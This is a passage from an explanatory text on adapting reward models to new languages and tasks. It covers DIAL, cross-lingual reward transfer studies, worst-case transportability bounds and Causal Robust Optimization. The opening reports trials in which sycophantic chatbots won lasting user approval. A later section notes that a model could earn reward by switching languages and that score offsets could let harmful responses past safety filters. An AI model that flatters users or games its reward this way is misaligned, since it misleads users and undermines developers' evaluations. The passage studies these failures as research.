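In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The trials suggest that this would correct some faults better than others. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so measuring later would have corrected much of the error. But the sycophantic version in the trial by Ibrahim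 and colleagues kept its advantage for three weeks, and people felt increasingly understood by it, so rewarding long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval, would have rewarded sycophancy too.

OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several personalities. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on how developers build the models.

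## Preference labels for a language or task that has none

OpenAI had feedback from its own users, though that feedback may have rewarded flattery. A developer who moves into a new language or task often has no judgements from the target population. Suppose a company has thousands of English preference labels for its assistant and wants to launch in Korean, where it has only unlabelled prompts and responses. It can apply the English reward model unchanged, adapt it using the Korean text, or estimate how badly the reward model might fail.

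### Matching the features of two languages

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapt the reward model with a method called DIAL. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, which goes into two small networks. One is the reward head, which produces the score. The other is a critic, which learns to tell English embeddings from Korean ones, much like the adversary that guessed labellers' aims. The loss has two parts:

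source loss + λ × domain loss.

The source loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the English comparisons. The domain loss is the Wasserstein distance between the English and Korean embeddings. This is the smallest average distance we would have to move the English embeddings to make them match the Korean ones. If the English embeddings were at 0 and 2 on a line and the Korean ones at 1 and 3, the distance would be 1.

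The critic estimates this distance by assigning each embedding a number and maximizing the gap between the two languages' averages. A penalty keeps the numbers from changing by more than about one unit per unit of distance between embeddings, since the critic could otherwise widen the gap just by scaling up the numbers. The language model then changes its embeddings to narrow the gap, while the reward head keeps learning from the English labels.

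Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. Each part of the loss reduces one term on the right.

### What the transfer tests measured

The researchers tested four kinds of transfer with a small language model, Gemma 2B. To test transfer between languages, they translated questions and answers from three Reddit forums, where readers' votes show which answer they preferred, into Korean, Thai and Chinese. To test transfer to noisy text, they trained on formal rewrites of Reddit posts and tested on the originals. They also tried learning a safety dataset from ten labelled examples, and transferring from scores for fragments of student essays to scores for whole essays.

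The table gives accuracy for the first three and rank correlation with human scores for the essays. The language and noisy-text figures are averages over forums and languages.

| Training | New language | Noisy text | Ten examples | Whole essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted language model) | 56% | 55% | 63% | 0.39 |
| Source labels | 62% | 67% | 85% | 0.51 |
| Source labels, plus practice at writing the preferred source responses | 61% | 65% | 75% | 0.56 |
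| Source labels, plus practice at predicting target text | 62% | 65% | 73% | 0.56 |
| DIAL | 66% | 70% | 92% | 0.56 |
| Target labels | 66% | 73% | 100% | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well across languages as a model trained on target labels. But those labels were the original votes attached to translated answers, so no Korean, Thai or Chinese speaker had judged anything in their own language. The test measures whether a reward model can recognise the same answer in another language, not whether speakers of that language would like it. The noisy-text test also used the same votes for source and target.

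The essay test is more informative because human graders scored the whole essays separately from the fragments. On this test, DIAL did better than training on source labels alone, but no better than the other two adaptations and far worse than a model trained on essay scores.

DIAL can help when the source labels fit a misleading rule. In a test of picking the odd one out of five foods, where guessing would score 20%, a model trained on one category of food had 32% accuracy on others. DIAL raised this to 56%. Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, to adapt the reward model as the language model's responses moved away from the labelled ones. Training was faster with DIAL on a small set of prompts that tested when to refuse.

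### Newer results on reward transfer between languages

Reward models often rank answers well in languages for which they had no preference labels, even without adaptation. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, an early test, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a reward model from another language. People preferred the resulting models to models without this training in up to about 70% of cases.

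Translated labels can even work worse than the English originals. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and trained a reward model on each version. On translated tests, the English-trained model beat the one trained in the test language by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points on average. The researchers think this is because English training better preserves what the underlying model already represents about other languages. The advantage was largest for reasoning, where the right answer is the same in every language. On Chinese chat, the English-trained models scored 11 and 14 points lower than the Chinese-trained ones.

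In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a newer reward model whose preference training was entirely in English. It picked the better of two responses 88.2% of the time across 23 languages. They had language models write 64 responses to each prompt, paired the best-scoring response with a much lower-scoring one, and trained the models on those pairs. The trained models won 28 of 30 comparisons with the originals, although the judges were also language models.

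Their method works within one language at a time, so it needs only the ranking. Scores transfer less well across languages than rankings do. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automatic evaluators the same content in 23 languages and found that they gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web. One reward model ranked responses correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when the same cut-off for acceptable responses was used in both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

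Ranking accuracy can't reveal this problem. Adding five points to the score of every Ukrainian response doesn't change which of two Ukrainian responses ranks higher, but it lets more harmful ones past a safety filter. It might also teach a model to earn reward by switching languages. A separate cut-off for each language would help, but it relies on identifying the language correctly, and in one test a language detector mistook 44% of mixed English and Hindi prompts for English.

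Transfer is also weaker for some languages with little training text. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable for smaller Indian ones, and adds a few examples to the prompt to make them more reliable. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, found that training data in the language itself mattered more for Swahili and Telugu.

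### When tastes reverse

Translation is still the usual source of preference labels for new languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, has a language model translate 3,000 UltraFeedback comparisons into each of five languages. But the translated labels reflect the original judges' preferences, which speakers of the new language may not share.

Suppose that half of all responses are direct and half are tactful, in both English and the target language, and that every comparison pairs one with the other. English users choose the direct response 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels will always pick the direct response. Two worlds fit everything the company has:

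| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English users who choose the direct response | 80% | 80% |
| Target responses that are direct | 50% | 50% |
| Target users who choose the direct response | 80% | 20% |
| Target choices the reward model predicts correctly | 80% | 20% |

If directness is the only feature in the embeddings, the two languages' embeddings match perfectly and the Wasserstein distance is zero in both worlds. DIAL would produce the same reward model in each, and in world 2 its predictions would be wrong four times out of five. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the same true reward determines preferences in both languages.

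In a selection diagram, world 2 has a selection node at the label L. Matching features can help when the populations differ in their prompts or responses, but unlabelled text contains no information about how people judge it. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes another option, translating responses into English before scoring them, but this would still apply English users' taste.

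Features can also match in the wrong way even when tastes agree. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a model trained on lists of fruit with one vegetable and tested on lists of vegetables with one fruit. The model could match fruit in one set with vegetables in the other and still have learned the rule "not a fruit", which would pick a vegetable from the test list instead of the fruit.

Some evidence suggests that tastes differ between countries. In *PLURAL* (2026), people preferred a culturally tuned model to the plain one 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. People elsewhere might also have preferred the tuned model, but some participants praised its answers specifically for reflecting their own culture. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer and Abidi, 2025) found that prompts tailored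 to the recipient's culture can make workplace e-mails translated between English and Japanese fit that culture better. This suggests that a plain translation can keep the meaning but express it in a way that doesn't suit the recipient's culture.

### The worst error compatible with the data

Even when the data can't determine how well a reward model will do in the target language or task, they may still limit how badly it can do. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, look for the largest target error compatible with the source data and a selection diagram. Like the bounds for signals that nobody recorded together, this worst-case error doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

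The main example has ten yes-or-no features (C), a label (Y), and two other yes-or-no measurements (W and Z). The label depends on whether an odd number of the features are "yes", but a hidden factor (H) flips it 20% of the time. In the sources, W records H nearly perfectly. Z equals the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. The features and W may behave differently in the target.

```
   S ----> C ----> Y ----> Z
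                   ^       ^
                   |       |
                   H ----> W <---- S
```

In preference data, C could be features of an answer, Y whether the user likes it, W a sign of the user's mood, and Z whether the user copies the answer afterwards. The paper compares three ways to predict the label:

| Predictor | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
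| Features and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Features only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses the features and W has the lowest error across the two sources, because W lets it correct for the hidden flips. In this target W is random, so the predictor does about as well as guessing. The features are the label's only observed causes. A predictor that uses them alone is equally accurate everywhere, but it can't correct for the flips.

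Z is an effect of the label rather than a cause. It predicts the label well in all three populations because the process that produces Z from the label and W is the same in each, and Z depends only slightly on W.

So a predictor may transfer badly even if it fits the sources well or uses causes. Transfer depends on which mechanisms the predictor relies on and whether they change. Directness may cause people's choices in both English and the target language, but a reward model based on it can still fail because the mechanism that produces the label has changed. Z also can't help a company choose which answer to show, because a user copies an answer only after seeing it, though it could help the company estimate satisfaction from its logs.

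The 49% and 4% are for one particular target. For other targets that fit the diagram, we can work out the worst cases by hand. If W always recorded the opposite of the hidden factor, the predictor that uses W would be wrong 100% of the time. Z can be wrong only when it copies W, which happens 10% of the time, so its error can't exceed 10%. Using the features alone still gives an error of 20%. A company that wanted the lowest worst-case error would therefore choose Z.

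### How the search works

Larger problems need a systematic search, which Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate with one input, one label and a hidden factor that affects both. For example, the input could be whether a user gets a direct or a tactful answer, and the label could be whether the user likes it. The predictor predicts that users will like tactful answers and dislike direct ones.

There are two sources. In source A, users judge answers by the same mechanism as the target's users, but the service chooses styles differently. In source B, the service chooses styles as the target's does, but users judge answers differently.

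However complicated the hidden factor is, each user must belong to one of four types: those who like both styles, neither, only direct answers or only tactful ones. Each user also gets one of two styles, so eight shares describe a population. The search looks for shares in all three populations that meet these conditions:

- The shares for A and B reproduce the data from A and B.
- The four types are as common in the target as in A.
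- Each style is as common in the target as in B.

Among all such shares, it picks those that give the predictor the largest error in the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this is the largest error possible under any model that fits the data and the diagram. In this example, the conditions and the error are linear in the shares, so standard software can solve the problem exactly.

With the example's numbers, rounded, the predictor is wrong for about 10% of users in A and 5% in B. Only 14% of users in B get direct answers. The following target meets every condition:

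| Type of user | Source A | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Like neither style | 72%, all shown direct answers | 72%, all shown tactful answers |
| Like both styles | 18%, all shown tactful answers | 14% shown direct answers, 4% tactful |
| Like only direct answers | 10%, half shown each style | 10%, all shown tactful answers |
| Predictor's error | 10% | 96% |

Both columns contain the same types of users, but the service shows them different styles. In A, users who like nothing always get direct answers, so the predictor correctly expects them to be dissatisfied. In the target, they get tactful answers, and the predictor is wrong about all of them.

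Jalaldoust and colleagues searched with neural networks and reported a worst case of 18% for this predictor. The predictor does far worse on the target in the table, so the search seems to have stopped well before the maximum. In the example with ten features, the search gave 90% for the predictor that uses W, where the exact worst case is 100%, and about 5% for the one that uses Z, where it is 10%. The ranking was right, but the numbers weren't safe to use as guarantees, because a search that stops early can only err by underestimating the worst case.

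### Training against the worst case

The same search can be used to train a predictor. The method, called Causal Robust Optimization, alternates between finding a bad target and learning to handle it:

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Search for the target population in which it does worst, among those that fit the source data and the diagram.
3. Generate data from that population and add them to a collection.
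4. Retrain the predictor to make its largest error on any dataset in the collection as small as possible.
5. Repeat until the search can't find a target that is noticeably worse than those in the collection.

With unlimited data and a search that always finds the true worst case, training produces a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error. In the example with ten features, the trained predictor used only Z.

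Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested the method on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to say whether a digit was five or higher. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but the diagram allowed any relationship between colour and label in the target.

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Lowest average error on the sources | about 95% |
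| Lowest error on the harder source | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work equally well in every source | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Causal Robust Optimization | about 25% |

Training for the harder source doesn't help much, because it protects only against mixtures of the two sources, and colour is linked to the same digits in both. Causal Robust Optimization first generated a target in which green nearly always meant a high digit, then one in which red nearly always meant a high digit. A predictor that had to handle both targets learned to ignore colour, and its error matched that of a classifier trained on images without colour.

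The comparison isn't quite fair, as the paper acknowledges, because only this method had the diagram, which marked colour as the thing that could change. The researchers had in effect supplied much of the answer, which the other methods had to infer from two sources in which colour was always useful.

Two medical simulations gave mixed results. In the lung cancer simulation, all three predictors kept a squared error of about 0.4 when smoking behaviour changed. In the Alzheimer's simulation, which tested prediction in a hospital with no data, two predictors that used blood pressure fell to chance level in the worst case, because the mechanism behind blood pressure could change. A predictor that used a symptom of the disease did better. Like Z, the symptom is an effect of the variable being predicted.

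### When the bound is too wide

For the company with English labels, a selection node at L leaves the worst-case error at 100%. Even a bound of 60% would be little help, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. A company that cared only about the worst case would prefer guessing to any model with a bound above 50%, including one that is probably right 80% of the time. Choosing by the worst case alone is too cautious unless the worst case is plausible or a mistake would do serious harm.

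A bound is enough for a decision if it falls below the error the company will accept, and stronger assumptions can lower the bound. Suppose the English reward model is wrong for 20% of English choices, and the company assumes that at most a quarter of target users have the opposite taste, while the rest choose as English users do. The target error is then at most 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. But the company needs a reason to believe the one-quarter limit, and unlabelled text can't provide one.

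Labels from the target are often a better way to narrow the range. One comparison from each of 100 randomly chosen target users would be more than enough to tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 20%. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* uses bounds from source data to decide which options to try first in the target, so a bound that is too wide to settle a question can still reduce the experimentation needed.

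Some researchers now collect or use labels of this kind. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts a general reward model with PRISM ratings from one country at a time, for seven countries including Chile and Israel. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes labels from five countries, with confirmed native speakers in all of them except India. Annotators had to write their feedback in English so that the vendor could check its quality. This excluded people who speak no English, who may most need an assistant in their own language.

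### The cost of applying the method to text

The number of types grows extremely fast with the number of causes. A yes-or-no label with one yes-or-no cause has four types, as in the example with two styles. With k such causes, it has 2^(2^k) types, which is 16 for two causes, about 4.3 billion for five and more than 10^300 for ten.

Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace the list of types with a neural network for each mechanism. Populations that share a mechanism use the same network, and the networks are trained to make the target error high while still fitting the data from the source populations. The researchers don't need to search over mechanisms they can carry over directly. For the coloured digits, they first trained an image generator on the source data, so they only had to search over rules for choosing colours.

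They tested the method on simulated variables and images, not on text. A version for chatbots would need a generator that could, for example, make a response more direct without changing its accuracy. Language models can probably do this roughly, but any other changes they made would affect the bound. Each round of robust training would also require a new search, new responses and further training of the reward model.

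The company could save much of this cost by describing each response with a few scores, such as directness, length and correctness, and searching over those. But if target users also care about something the scores leave out, such as whether the assistant addresses them formally, the true error could be higher than the calculated worst case.
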